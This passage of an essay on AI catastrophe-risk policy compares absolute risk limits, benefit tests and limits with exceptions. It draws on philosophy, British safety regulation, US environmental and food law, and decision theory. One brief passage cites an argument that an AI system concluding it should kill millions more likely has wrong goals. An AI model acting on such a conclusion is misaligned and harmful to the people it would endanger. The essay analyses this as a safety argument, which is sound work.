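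Anthropic did use numbers for one of the risks, novel biological weapons. Mowshowitz reports that it estimated a 1 to 10 per cent chance that a given group would try to make one, a 1 to 10 per cent chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that somebody would then use the weapon. Its overall estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, and Mowshowitz considers even the top of that range too low. These figures seem to describe the danger from all sources, so Anthropic's models would account for only part of it. The company can therefore make rough estimates when it wants to, but the highest is 400 times the lowest, so a benefit test based on such estimates might settle little, however precise it looked.

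It is unclear what finding would have led Anthropic to answer "no". The February report does not name a level of risk at which the benefits would fall short, and three ratings had risen by August without changing the conclusion. Each determination covers the whole company's work, so a negative answer would imply that Anthropic should not have been operating at the frontier. Executives would find that much harder to accept than cancelling one product. Anthropic says that it does not want to preserve its position "at all costs", and that its argument will have to rely more on the benefits as risks rise. It has also held back individual models, including one that it uses only internally, but a company can do that without finding that its risks outweigh its benefits.

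Weighing had a more visible effect on safeguards. In February Anthropic had not extended its strictest filters to every request that might help someone make a novel biological weapon, partly because this could slow useful research in the life sciences. It was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would be worth the harm to society. By August, when Anthropic had more capable models, Mowshowitz was describing its biology filters as "draconian".

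## The case for limits that give way in exceptional cases

Suppose a new disease is killing a million people a month, and the only AI model that can design a vaccine in time carries a catastrophic risk slightly above its developer's limit. An absolute limit would forbid the model. A benefit test would permit it, but would also let the developer argue that benefits justify the risks of every other model it builds, and both of Anthropic's determinations favoured the company. A limit with exceptions is meant to avoid both problems by ignoring benefits unless the stakes are extremely high.

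One way to write such a rule is to permit a model if

*p* ≤ τ, or if *B* ≥ *k* × *p* × *L*,

where *k* is a large number that somebody fixes beforehand. If *k* is 100, Model Y from the earlier example, with its expected loss of 20 units, needs a benefit of at least 2,000. Its actual benefit of 50 passes an ordinary benefit test but falls far short of this one. If Y could end the epidemic, and its benefit rose to 5,000, it would qualify.

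### A duty with a breaking point

Moral philosophers call this kind of rule threshold deontology, or moderate deontology. Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results. For example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy person to save five patients who need organs. Absolutists never break such rules, so they must allow a catastrophe if only breaking a rule would prevent it, as Cook points out in a thesis defending the moderate view. Threshold deontologists think the duty holds until keeping it would have extremely bad consequences. The legal philosopher Michael Moore argued in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989) that nobody may torture an innocent person to save two others, but that it could be right if nothing else would stop terrorists from destroying a city with a nuclear weapon.

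Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, objected in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that no principle fixes where the threshold lies. If saving a thousand lives justifies torture, why doesn't saving 900? He also thought any threshold would give odd results near the line. Suppose the threshold is a thousand. If 999 people are in danger, the rule forbids torture and they die. If one more person is in danger, the rule permits torture and all thousand live. The 999 therefore have a reason to put someone else in danger.

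A developer could exploit the same feature. If Y's benefit were 1,990 units, the rule would forbid Y and the world would lose nearly all of that benefit. The developer would need only ten more units to get Y permitted, and it might find them by counting one more disease that the model could help cure.

*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a volume edited by Heidi Hurd, summarizes Alexander's charge that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary" and that deontologists add them only to escape counterexamples. Moore's best-known reply compares the problem to asking how many stones make a heap. Nobody can give the number, but heaps exist, and we can be just as sure that saving two people does not justify torture and that saving a city does. This answers the complaint that nobody can locate the line, but it does much less to address the odd results, since even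 with a blurred line the 999 people in danger would be better off if others were in danger too.

Regulators have an easier answer, because they do not have to claim that their threshold is a moral fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains that some consequentialists judge rules by their results and acts only by those rules. On that view, the threshold for an exception is like a voting age. Someone one day too young has a fair grievance, but a fixed age may still work better than testing each voter's maturity.

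Supporters of absolute limits also have to choose a number, τ, so the objection that *k* is arbitrary applies to their view too. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney describes the same worry about rules that permit an act when the chance that it breaks a duty is below some threshold. Such a threshold, he writes, "seems arbitrary and unmotivated". If arbitrariness does not rule out a τ of 1 in 1,000, it cannot by itself rule out a *k* of 100.

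Cook discusses a different worry, that a duty which yields to large enough benefits is merely one consideration among several. The formula supports this worry, because above τ the rule is a benefit test that multiplies the expected loss by 100. In practice, though, it would work differently from the ordinary benefit test. Nobody has to estimate benefits unless a developer applies for an exception, and the developer would have to overstate Y's benefit fortyfold for Y to pass. Under the ordinary test, doubling the estimate was enough for a bad version of Y to pass.

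### Britain's three regions of risk

British safety regulators have used a limit of this kind for decades. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees workplace safety, developed it for nuclear power stations. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces the agency's general approach to a 1992 document on nuclear risk, which divided risks into three regions. HSE published the general version in 2001 as *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

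| Region | A person's yearly risk of death | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep ordinary precautions in place |

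HSE regards a risk in the top region as "unacceptable whatever the level of benefits associated with the activity", but this limit is not absolute. An operator who cannot reduce the risk must stop unless there are "exceptional reasons for the activity or practice to be retained", and whoever applies the rule has considerable discretion over what counts as exceptional.

In the middle region, people tolerate a risk for the sake of the benefits as long as the operator keeps reducing it. The operator must add a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the danger it would remove, a test that British judges set in a 1949 case about a coal mine. The test applies to each precaution rather than to the activity as a whole, so a very profitable factory cannot use its profits to justify leaving out a cheap guard rail. An AI developer under this regime would have to keep improving its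 safeguards even when its model was already below τ, which a limit alone does not require.

HSE conceded in 2001 that most British industries do much better than its upper limits, so regulators have seldom had to decide whether to make an exception. The framework's long survival is therefore weak evidence that the exception would stay narrow if many powerful companies wanted to use it. HSE's numbers also may not transfer to AI, because, as HSE cautioned in its nuclear document, hazards differ between industries and people accept some more readily than others. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, criticise how engineers already use such targets.

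The difficulty can be large for catastrophic risk from AI, where two HSE criteria give very different limits. If AI had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would equal HSE's limit for members of the public. But HSE also has a criterion for accidents with many victims, which treats an accident that kills 50 people as intolerable if its chance is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. Allowing the same expected number of deaths per year for an event that kills eight billion people would give a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE wrote these criteria with chemical plants in mind, not human extinction, so neither figure is an official limit for extinction risk.

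### The fish that stopped a dam

American lawmakers have twice written an absolute rule and later loosened it. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 required federal agencies to ensure that nothing they authorised, funded or carried out would jeopardise an endangered species. A few months earlier, a zoologist had discovered the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in a stretch of the Little Tennessee River that the Tennessee Valley Authority planned to flood with its Tellico Dam. The dam was nearly complete by the time the dispute reached the Supreme Court. Congress had spent more than $100 million on the project, and a lower court thought that abandoning it would waste $53 million.

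The U.S. Supreme Court stopped the dam by six votes to three in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had intended to halt extinctions "whatever the cost", and that judges had no authority to make "such fine utilitarian calculations" as weighing the millions of dollars lost against the fish. A 1966 law had told agencies to protect habitats only as far as was practicable and consistent with their main purposes, and Burger relied partly on the fact that Congress left those words out in 1973. The Seoul commitments do not mention benefits, which supports a similar inference.

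Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, had "little doubt" that Congress would amend the Act. It did so within five months. The amendment created a committee of senior officials, soon nicknamed the God Squad, that can exempt a project if at least five of its seven members find that:

- there is no reasonable and prudent alternative;
- the project is in the public interest, and its benefits clearly outweigh those of any course that would conserve the species;
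- it matters to a whole region or to the nation;
- nobody has made irreversible commitments to it while the agencies were still consulting about the species.

The committee must also require measures to limit the damage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Act (ESA)*, the agency behind the project, a company that has been refused a permit, or the state's governor can ask the committee for an exemption. The Interior Department's *Endangered Species Committee* describes the process as being for "extremely rare situations".

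Tellico's supporters expected the committee to save the dam, but in January 1979 it unanimously refused. Charles Schultze, President Carter's chief economist and a member of the committee, said the project was 95 per cent complete and still not worth the cost of finishing. Congress then exempted Tellico by name in a spending bill, which Carter signed, and the authority filled the reservoir that November. The species survived because biologists had moved some fish to another river and later found more elsewhere. In 2022 the government took it off the endangered list.

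Congress had to act because money had already been spent and jobs had been promised to a poor region. But the exemption process worked as intended when it examined Tellico, a popular project, and rejected it. The project went ahead because legislators who disliked that decision had the power to change the rule. That danger exists for any limit, with or without exceptions.

The ban still covers every federal project without an exemption, and before 2026 the committee had granted only two, for a Wyoming dam in 1979 and some Oregon timber sales in 1992. The Congressional Research Service notes that nobody ever applied for one even in California's long disputes over water.

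On 31 March 2026, however, the committee exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. Wyner (2026), in *Don't let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species*, a campaign page for the environmental group Earthjustice Action, complains that the members met for 15 minutes, heard nothing from the public and voted unanimously. Farah (2026), in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*, reported that in June a federal judge dismissed a challenge to the government's analysis of the drilling because the exemption had made the challenge moot.

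The Act also has a much easier route to an exemption, which the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2026) examined in March. If the defence secretary finds an exemption necessary for national security, the committee must grant it without weighing anything. A similar clause in an AI law could easily become the usual way around the limit. A U.S. House of Representatives committee has reported a bill that would expand both the Act's exemption process and eligibility for it.

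### A ban that better instruments made stricter

The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to American food law in 1958, barred regulators from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, regardless of its dose or usefulness. At the time, chemists could detect only fairly large residues, and scientists knew of few carcinogens. As laboratories learned to measure parts per billion and tested many more substances on animals, the clause came to prohibit additives that posed much smaller risks.

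Officials tried to create an exception for trivial risks. In 1986 the Food and Drug Administration approved a dye, Orange No. 17, after estimating its lifetime cancer risk at 1 in 19 billion. A federal appeals court overturned the approval the next year because the parallel clause for colourings had no such exception. In 1992 another court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not make an exception for trivial risks from pesticides either.

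The pesticide rule was also inconsistent. It set an absolute limit for residues that became concentrated in processed food, but let regulators weigh benefits for residues on raw crops. The National Research Council warned in 1987 that a strict reading could keep out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers went on using a more dangerous older one. This problem resembles the earlier complaint that an absolute limit permits Model X and forbids Model Y.

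The court rulings meant that the agency would have to withdraw many pesticides. Before that happened, Congress took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause in 1996 and required "a reasonable certainty of no harm" for both raw and processed food. Regulators have generally taken this to mean a lifetime cancer risk of no more than about 1 in a million. They must also consider all the ways people encounter a pesticide, and normally add a tenfold safety margin for children. These additions benefited environmental groups, and farmers gained from the end of the zero-risk rule. The House passed the bill without a dissenting vote.

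The 1996 law has an unusually well-designed exception. The agency may keep an existing residue limit that fails the cancer standard if the pesticide protects consumers from a greater health risk, or if losing it would significantly disrupt the food supply. Even then, the yearly risk may not exceed ten times the usual level, the lifetime risk may not exceed twice the usual level, and the residue must still be safe for children. After five years, the agency must check whether the reason for the exception still holds. Benefits can therefore raise the permitted lifetime risk from about 1 in a million to at most about 2 in a million.

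The original clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration used it to ban Red No. 3 from food because the dye causes tumours in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism behind those tumours does not occur in humans.

### Whether people mean "never"

Legislators may have loosened these rules partly because voters had never wanted them to be absolute. Baron and Leshner (2000) tested how firmly people hold values that they say they would not trade for anything. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, they interviewed 50 students about 13 acts, such as felling an old-growth forest or building a dam that threatens many fish with extinction. The students called 57 per cent of the acts unacceptable however great the benefits. When asked to imagine benefits that would change their minds, they could do so for about half of these acts,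 but they changed their original answer for only about a tenth.

Other versions of the experiment, run online, found a somewhat larger effect. In one with 44 participants, people gave up their absolute answer 40 per cent of the time when they thought of a counterexample and 5 per cent of the time when they could not. In another, some participants looked for counterexamples to half of the items. Absolute answers fell from 48 to 34 per cent on those items and barely changed on the rest, so finding an exception to one absolute did not make people doubt their others.

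Lower probabilities had a clearer effect. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to act as regulators deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat. When participants said that they would accept no chance of a harm, or that the wheat was unacceptable even without that harm, they still approved the wheat 43 per cent of the time if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million. The figure dropped to 7.5 per cent when the chance of harm was 1 in 10. Many people who say "never" therefore seem to have something like τ in mind, though Baron and Leshner allow that these people may be treating very small probabilities as zero.

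The researchers conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". That seems too strong, since most absolute answers did not change when challenged with counterexamples. The samples were also small, the choices were hypothetical, and no question concerned human extinction, where people may be more stubborn. One result does favour the middle position. When another 50 people could choose from a longer list of answers, they judged 28 per cent of acts unacceptable as a general rule but open to exceptions "if we are sure enough", and could imagine no acceptable case for 38 per cent.

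In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied how people judge someone else who makes such a trade-off. They told 228 participants about Robert, a hospital manager who could save Johnny, a five-year-old in need of a new liver. In one version, the operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. Tetlock and colleagues call this a taboo trade-off because it sets money against a life. In the other, Robert had one liver and two dying boys, which they call a tragic trade-off. Some participants read that he decided quickly, and others that he thought long and hard.

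Participants rated their outrage from 1 to 7. It averaged 5.4 when Robert chose the money, 1.5 when he used the budget to save Johnny without hesitation, and 3.4 when he saved Johnny after agonising, so even considering the money counted against him. When two boys' lives were at stake, the pattern reversed, and outrage was lower when he took his time (3.2) than when he decided quickly (4.4).

The two versions describe different choices, and a person can reasonably object more to trading a child's life for salaries than for another child's life, so framing may not explain the whole difference in reactions. Cases where only the description changes are better evidence of framing's effect. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as routine or tragic, for instance by pointing out that a million dollars of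 hospital equipment might save other patients. Factual arguments also change some people's minds. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post on this research, reports that opposition to markets in organs and adoption fell from 90 to 60 per cent once people had heard answers to their objections.

Baron and Leshner mention a related effect, in which some people who would not destroy a forest for economic gain would do so to prevent an economic loss, even though the same money can usually be described as a gain or a loss. A developer that wants an exception could likewise describe delayed revenue as lives lost to delay. The developer might be right, but the fact that this description is persuasive is not evidence that it is true.

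### Writing the exception in advance

The conditions for an exception should be facts that an outsider can check, because a developer could redescribe its product to fit a vague condition such as "very large benefits". A better condition might require that a public health authority has declared an emergency, that the model can do something specific about it, and that no safer model can do the same. The conditions have to be written before the model exists, while nobody yet has money or reputation at stake in whether it qualifies.

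Exceptions could have a ceiling, as they do in the pesticide law. If an AI regulator copied that law's factor of two, with τ at 0.001, no exception could permit a risk above 0.002. Model Y would barely qualify in the epidemic, but a model with a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe would not, however many people it might cure. A ceiling also limits the damage from Alexander's problem, since a developer that clears the bar by exaggerating gains permission for only a little more risk. In some truly desperate case, though, the ceiling would wrongly rule out an exception. Permission should also lapse when the emergency ends.

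Someone other than the developer should decide whether a case meets the conditions. OpenAI's escape clause states its conditions in advance and requires a public announcement, but OpenAI itself judges whether they hold. Moving the decision to government is not enough if the officials answer to a president who has already promised the result. An emergency panel whose members serve fixed terms and need more than a bare majority would help. It would also have to decide within days, whereas the species committee's full procedure can take months.

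Whoever decides on an exception should publish the reasons, including the estimates of risk and benefit, and leave out only details that would help an attacker. Executives and officials are unlikely to publish them voluntarily. Robert's critics punished him for thinking about the money even when he went on to save the child, so anyone who weighs a catastrophe against a benefit has good reason to do it in private. The rule therefore has to make publication a condition of the exception, so that a developer may not proceed until the decision is published.

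## Whether strict priority for avoiding catastrophe is coherent

Many philosophers favor rules with exceptions, and one reason is that almost every act carries some risk, which critics argue makes absolute rules unworkable. If the critics are right, a developer who puts avoiding catastrophe ahead of everything else has made a mistake in reasoning, whatever the evidence about AI.

The charge of incoherence applies to both strict, or lexical, priority for avoiding catastrophe and the milder absolute limit in the Seoul commitments, which rules out only chances of catastrophe above a threshold τ. Some objections defeat strict priority but not the limit, and others defeat only the limit.

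### Choices with no break-even probability

Economists usually judge whether choices under risk are rational by the axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Anyone whose preferences satisfy them all acts as though each outcome had a numerical value, or utility, and always picks the option with the highest average utility. One of the axioms is continuity. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires some probability *q*, strictly between 0 and 1, at which they would be indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability *q* and C with probability 1 − *q*.

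Let A be a world with a cure for cancer, B the world as it is, and C a catastrophe. Continuity implies that some chance of catastrophe is small enough to be worth accepting for the cure. The break-even probability, 1 − *q*, is the chance of catastrophe at which risking it for the cure is exactly as good as keeping the world as it is. Strict priority for avoiding catastrophe violates continuity because it allows no break-even probability. Someone with this priority takes the cure if it carries no risk and refuses it if it carries any, so they are never indifferent.

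Modelling strict priority by giving catastrophe infinitely negative utility leads to absurd results. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a doctor with three drugs for a fatal disease. Each would cure the patient, but the chances of a deadly reaction are 20 per cent, 1 per cent and 1 in 100 million. If death has infinitely negative utility, any chance of it has infinitely negative expected utility, so all three drugs score the same and the doctor may prescribe any of them.

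In *Multidimensional Utilities* (1954), the mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom, kept the others, and gave each option a list of numbers instead of one. Options are ranked by the first number, and each later number matters only if all the earlier ones are tied. A developer could put the negative of the chance of catastrophe first and the expected benefit second. Holding back then scores (0, 0), Model X scores (−0.0005, 3) and Model Y scores (−0.002, 50). Holding back ranks first and Y last, and raising Y's benefit to a billion would not change the order.

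This ranking compares every pair of options and contains no cycles, so strict priority is not self-contradictory. Critics have to show that it gives implausible answers. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) uses the same mathematics to defend a public official who refuses to trade pedestrians' lives for passengers' enjoyment of faster cars.

### Benefits that never get a turn

Strict priority can easily give implausible answers. A friend has a headache, and the nearest painkillers are a short drive away, but the drive has a tiny chance of killing somebody. If lives have strict priority over headaches, the friend must go without painkillers, even if the same drive would also help a million other people with headaches. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) applies the point to charity. Donors who ranked great art strictly above large improvements in poor people's lives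 would have to give everything to art schools, since any student has some small chance of producing a masterpiece.

Suppose one AI model would save a million lives a year, while another is useless but has a one-in-a-trillion lower chance of causing catastrophe. Strict priority favours the useless model. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the difference in risk amounts to less than a hundredth of a life in expectation. Even if we include Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, it amounts to 10,000 lives.

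Under strict priority, benefits count only when two options carry exactly the same chance of catastrophe, which almost never happens. Developers cannot estimate such chances to anything like twelve decimal places, so the choice between two models would depend on differences too small to estimate. Maxipok would have the same result if applied without exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes this way of modelling absolute duties as "implausibly fanatical".

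A rule that covered only acts certain to cause a catastrophe would hardly ever apply because, as Huemer points out, almost nothing is certain. The remaining possibility is a threshold between zero and certainty, such as the one in the Seoul promise.

### How permitted risks add up

The best-known objection to thresholds comes from Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Her moral code lets her kill a skier who means to cause the deaths but absolutely forbids killing one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose she may shoot when the chance that she will kill an unaware skier is below 10 per cent, and she puts the chance that each skier is unaware at 6 per cent. She may shoot either one. But the chance that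 at least one of them is unaware is 1 − 0.94<sup>2</sup>, or 11.6 per cent, so she may not shoot both. If she replies that she judges each shot separately, she has to explain why she may fire two bullets but not a single bullet that would hit both skiers.

Huemer thinks any such threshold violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two actions is fine whether or not you also take the other, it should be fine to take both.

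For AI the problem is more than a puzzle. With τ at 1 in 1,000, a model that carries exactly that risk is acceptable. If developers release a hundred of them and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>100</sup> = 9.5 per cent.

The twenty Seoul signatories could reach that total with five models each without any of them breaking its promise. The risks may not be independent, though. If all the risk came from one hidden flaw shared by all hundred models, the combined chance of catastrophe could be as low as 1 in 1,000. Models from the same company often have similar training and safeguards, so the true figure for a single developer is probably between the figures for independent and fully shared risks.

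A developer can also get under a threshold by dividing up the ways in which a single model could go wrong. Martin Smith imagines ten million pills, ten of them poisoned, and a person who ignores any risk below 1 in 5 million. The chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is 1 in 10 million, which is below the threshold, but the chance of picking one of the ten is 1 in a million, which is above it. Whether the person may offer a friend a pill therefore depends on whether they treat each poisoned pill as a separate risk or treat poisoning as a single risk.

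Company frameworks raise the same question, because they assess weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control separately. A model with a 0.0008 chance of causing a catastrophe in each of these three ways would meet a limit of 0.001 in every category, yet its total risk would be about 0.0024. Smith's own solution is to ignore an outcome only if it would be abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation. Splitting an outcome into parts does not make any part more abnormal. This solution works well for car journeys, but nobody yet knows what is normal for a technology as new as frontier AI.

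### A jump and a coin toss

Thresholds also treat a small increase in risk that crosses the limit more severely than a larger increase below it. When a model's risk rises from 0.0005 to 0.001, the expected loss in the earlier example grows by 5 units and the limit does not apply. When the risk rises from 0.001 to 0.0011, the expected loss grows by only 1 unit, but no benefit is enough to justify it. This looks bizarre as a moral theory but is much less worrying as a rule for companies. Speed limits work the same way, and drivers accept them without believing that one extra mile an hour turns safe driving into dangerous driving.

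The limit can also permit a plan and then forbid carrying it out. It forbids releasing Model Y, whose chance of catastrophe is 0.002. But suppose the developer plans to toss a coin and release Y only if it lands heads. The plan's chance of catastrophe is half of 0.002, or 0.001, which meets the limit. If the coin lands heads, the chance rises to 0.002 and the limit forbids the release.

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training AI systems to refuse certain acts however much good would follow, and he accepts that his proposal has a similar oddity. He imagines a man pointing a revolver at a woman, with one of its hundred chambers loaded. Pulling the trigger will kill her and save many others if the chamber that comes up is loaded, but will only frighten her if it is empty. If the man may not kill for any benefit but may take a 1 per cent risk of killing, he should not pull the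 trigger when he knows the chamber is loaded or when he knows it is empty, but he should pull it when he does not know which.

This violates the sure-thing principle, under which someone who ought to do something whether or not an event happens ought to do it. Hausner's dictionary ranking obeys the principle, so strict priority does better here than the milder limit. Barrington replies that the usual defence of the principle is that people who break it end up with worse outcomes, and that someone with duties as well as goals does not judge acts by their outcomes alone. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't make the coin toss look sensible. A regulator can remove the loophole by applying the limit at the moment of release, after any coin toss.

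### Counting risk person by person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend thresholds by asking what each individual is entitled to object to. On their view, the marksman needs a low enough chance of wronging each skier, taken separately. Each skier's chance of being innocent is still 6 per cent if the marksman shoots both, so neither is entitled to object, however many bullets the marksman uses.

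The defence works because each shot endangers a different person. If each release instead risks a catastrophe that would kill everyone, then after the hundred releases each person on Earth has faced a 9.5 per cent chance of death and can object to that total. Huemer noticed that the problem returns when several acts endanger the same person. He allowed that such cases are rarer, but acts that risk extinction always endanger the same people.

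Counting person by person has another awkward result when a disaster would kill some people and spare others. In one of Huemer's examples, a soldier can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer, along with its million inhabitants. A limit of 10 per cent per person permits only destroying the city. Likewise, an AI model certain to kill eight million people, chosen at random from eight billion, would meet a personal limit of τ, because it would expose each person to a risk of exactly 1 in 1,000.

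### A ceiling on what benefits can be worth

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that absolutists can answer their critics with orthodox expected utility theory, which keeps the continuity axiom. They give each additional benefit less value, so that the total approaches but never exceeds a ceiling, and they assign the worst outcome a disvalue greater than that ceiling.

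If the ceiling on *B* is 10 units and the loss from a catastrophe, *L*, is 10,000, the break-even probability, *B*/*L*, can never exceed 1 in 1,000. This is an absolute limit, because no benefit could justify a higher chance of catastrophe. Below the limit, a model's benefit must still outweigh its expected loss, so Model X fails because its benefit of 3 is smaller than its expected loss of 5. The jump also disappears, because the benefit a model needs rises steadily with its risk until no benefit is large enough.

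This is probably the neatest version of the absolute limit, but it has an implication that is hard to believe. If benefits lose value as they accumulate, curing the hundred-millionth cancer patient counts for almost nothing compared with curing the first. Martin Smith objects to treating people's wellbeing unequally even when only headaches are at stake, and with AI there may be lives on both sides. A defender would have to argue, as some people believe, that the end of humanity is a different kind of loss from any number of separate deaths. That argument would not justify giving the same priority to avoiding a catastrophe that killed a hundred million people and left everyone else to recover.

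Lee-Stronach identifies another difficulty, which is whether to count past benefits. If a developer starts from zero with each release, a hundred models can each be credited with almost the full 10 units, and their individually acceptable risks add up as before. If it includes the benefits of earlier releases, those benefits bring the total close to the ceiling, and a new vaccine may count for almost nothing.

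Barrington instead rounds the expected harm. His rule multiplies the chance of breaking a duty by the severity of the breach, rounds the result to the nearest step, and breaks ties by ordinary expected value. With steps of 20 units, X's expected loss of 5 rounds to zero, so X ties with holding back and then loses because its benefit is too small. Y's expected loss of 20 stays at 20, so Y loses to holding back whatever its benefit. If a developer had to choose between Y and a model with an expected loss of 25, both would round to 20 and benefits would decide. Unlike a simple threshold on probability, the rule treats a small chance of killing a billion people as far more serious than the same chance of killing one. However, each risk in a long series could still round to zero, however large their total. Barrington suggests using finer steps for someone who has already taken some risk, which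 amounts to keeping a running total.

### One budget for every release

A developer or regulator can keep that total openly by setting a limit on the combined risk of all releases. If the risks are independent, the rule is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ) ≤ τ,

and for small risks this is nearly the same as requiring that *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ stay at or below τ. Engineers call this kind of rule a chance constraint: planners may do as they like provided that the probability of a stated failure stays below a set level.

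| Number of releases | Combined risk if each carries 1 in 1,000 | Risk allowed for each if the total may not exceed 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1.0% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | about 1 in 1 million |

The budget solves the problem of the hundred releases and makes splitting a risk into smaller parts pointless, but early releases leave less of it for later ones. Suppose a developer releases Model X in January and uses half of a budget of 0.001. A medical model that arrives in June with a risk of 0.0008 and a benefit of 400 units then has to wait, even though X offers little benefit. The developer could withdraw X to make room, unless it has published the weights. A better plan would be to use the budget for the models that offer the most benefit for their risk. The medical model offers 500,000 units of benefit per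 unit of probability, while X offers 6,000. Benefits can then affect how the developer divides the budget, but they can never raise the total.

Somebody also has to choose the period that the risk budget covers. A budget of 1 in 1,000 every year allows a 9.5 per cent risk over a century, the same figure as for the hundred releases. A single budget for all time avoids this but would keep counting old risks against developers when those risks never led to harm and no longer threaten anybody.

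Huemer rejected limits on the total risk from a series of acts. His example is a criminal court system that convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the acceptable level. Over millions of trials, it would still almost certainly punish an innocent person, so a limit on the total risk would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice. If jurors counted only the trials they had sat on, someone who had served before would need stronger evidence than a newcomer. If they counted everyone's trials, the standard of proof would rise towards certainty.

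These are good reasons not to run courts that way, but they are less persuasive for catastrophes. Society has to keep trying suspects and can survive its mistakes, whereas nobody has to keep releasing frontier models, and society may not survive even one catastrophe. People should care about the total risk. Huemer's question about whose acts to count is still hard. If each of the twenty signatories used up its own risk budget of 1 in 1,000, the combined risk would be about 2 per cent. If they shared one budget, each company's release would leave less for the others, so some outside body would have to allocate shares, roughly as governments do with pollution permits.

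### When holding back is dangerous too

The examples so far assume that there is no risk of catastrophe if a developer holds back. But humanity could suffer a catastrophe without advanced AI, such as an engineered pandemic, and AI might help prevent it. Suppose Model Y would more than halve the risk of catastrophe from other causes.

| Chance of catastrophe | Hold back | Release Y |
|---|---|---|
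| From the model | 0 | 0.002 |
| From other causes | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Total (approximate) | 0.010 | 0.006 |

A developer whose goal is to minimise the chance of catastrophe should release Y, but one who accepts a constraint against imposing more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe on others should not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an agent-centred constraint as, roughly, a moral reason not to do something, without an equally strong reason to prevent other instances of it. Under a constraint against killing, for example, nobody may commit one murder to prevent two.

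If strict priority is treated as a goal, the developer would have to release Y even if Y did nothing else useful and made everybody poorer, because no cost can outweigh a lower chance of catastrophe. Campaigners who defend red lines by saying that avoiding catastrophe must come before everything else may therefore be arguing for crossing one.

The Seoul promise reads as a constraint. It concerns risks "posed by a model or system", and its strongest commitment is "not to develop or deploy". A company can keep the promise by doing nothing. The signatories did not promise to reduce the danger from pandemics, or to build a model whenever doing so would make the world safer on balance. The governments that arranged the commitments presumably wanted to lower total risk, and asked companies for a constraint as a means to that end.

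In the example, the constraint leaves the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent when it could have been 0.6 per cent. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the difference is 32 million expected deaths. Defenders of the constraint can point out that the people at risk have not consented to the developer's gamble, although they have not consented to the pandemic either.

A stronger defence is that whoever does the calculation may get it wrong. Barrington argues that if an AI system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is far more likely to have the wrong goals than to have found a case where its makers would want this. The same reasoning applies to companies that conclude that a model above the limit would lower the total risk. Suppose that only 1 in 1,000 models above the limit would do so, and that developers wrongly claim this for 5 per cent of the others. Among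 1,000 models, developers would make one correct claim and about 50 mistaken ones, so a regulator who ignored every claim would be right 98 per cent of the time. This result depends on how many models would lower the total risk. If 1 in 10 would, more than two-thirds of the claims would be correct, and ignoring them all would be hard to justify.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Critics of strict priority often recommend expected value instead, but it has its own form of fanaticism. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, 2024) describes the problem. Suppose a policy is certain to bring a million good future lives into being. Someone offers to replace it with a 90 per cent chance of ten million, then with a hundred million at 90 per cent of the previous chance, and so on. After 200 such trades, the prize is a million followed by 200 more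 zeros, and the chance of winning it is about 1 in 1.4 billion. Each trade looks like an improvement, but together they exchange a certain benefit for almost no chance of one.

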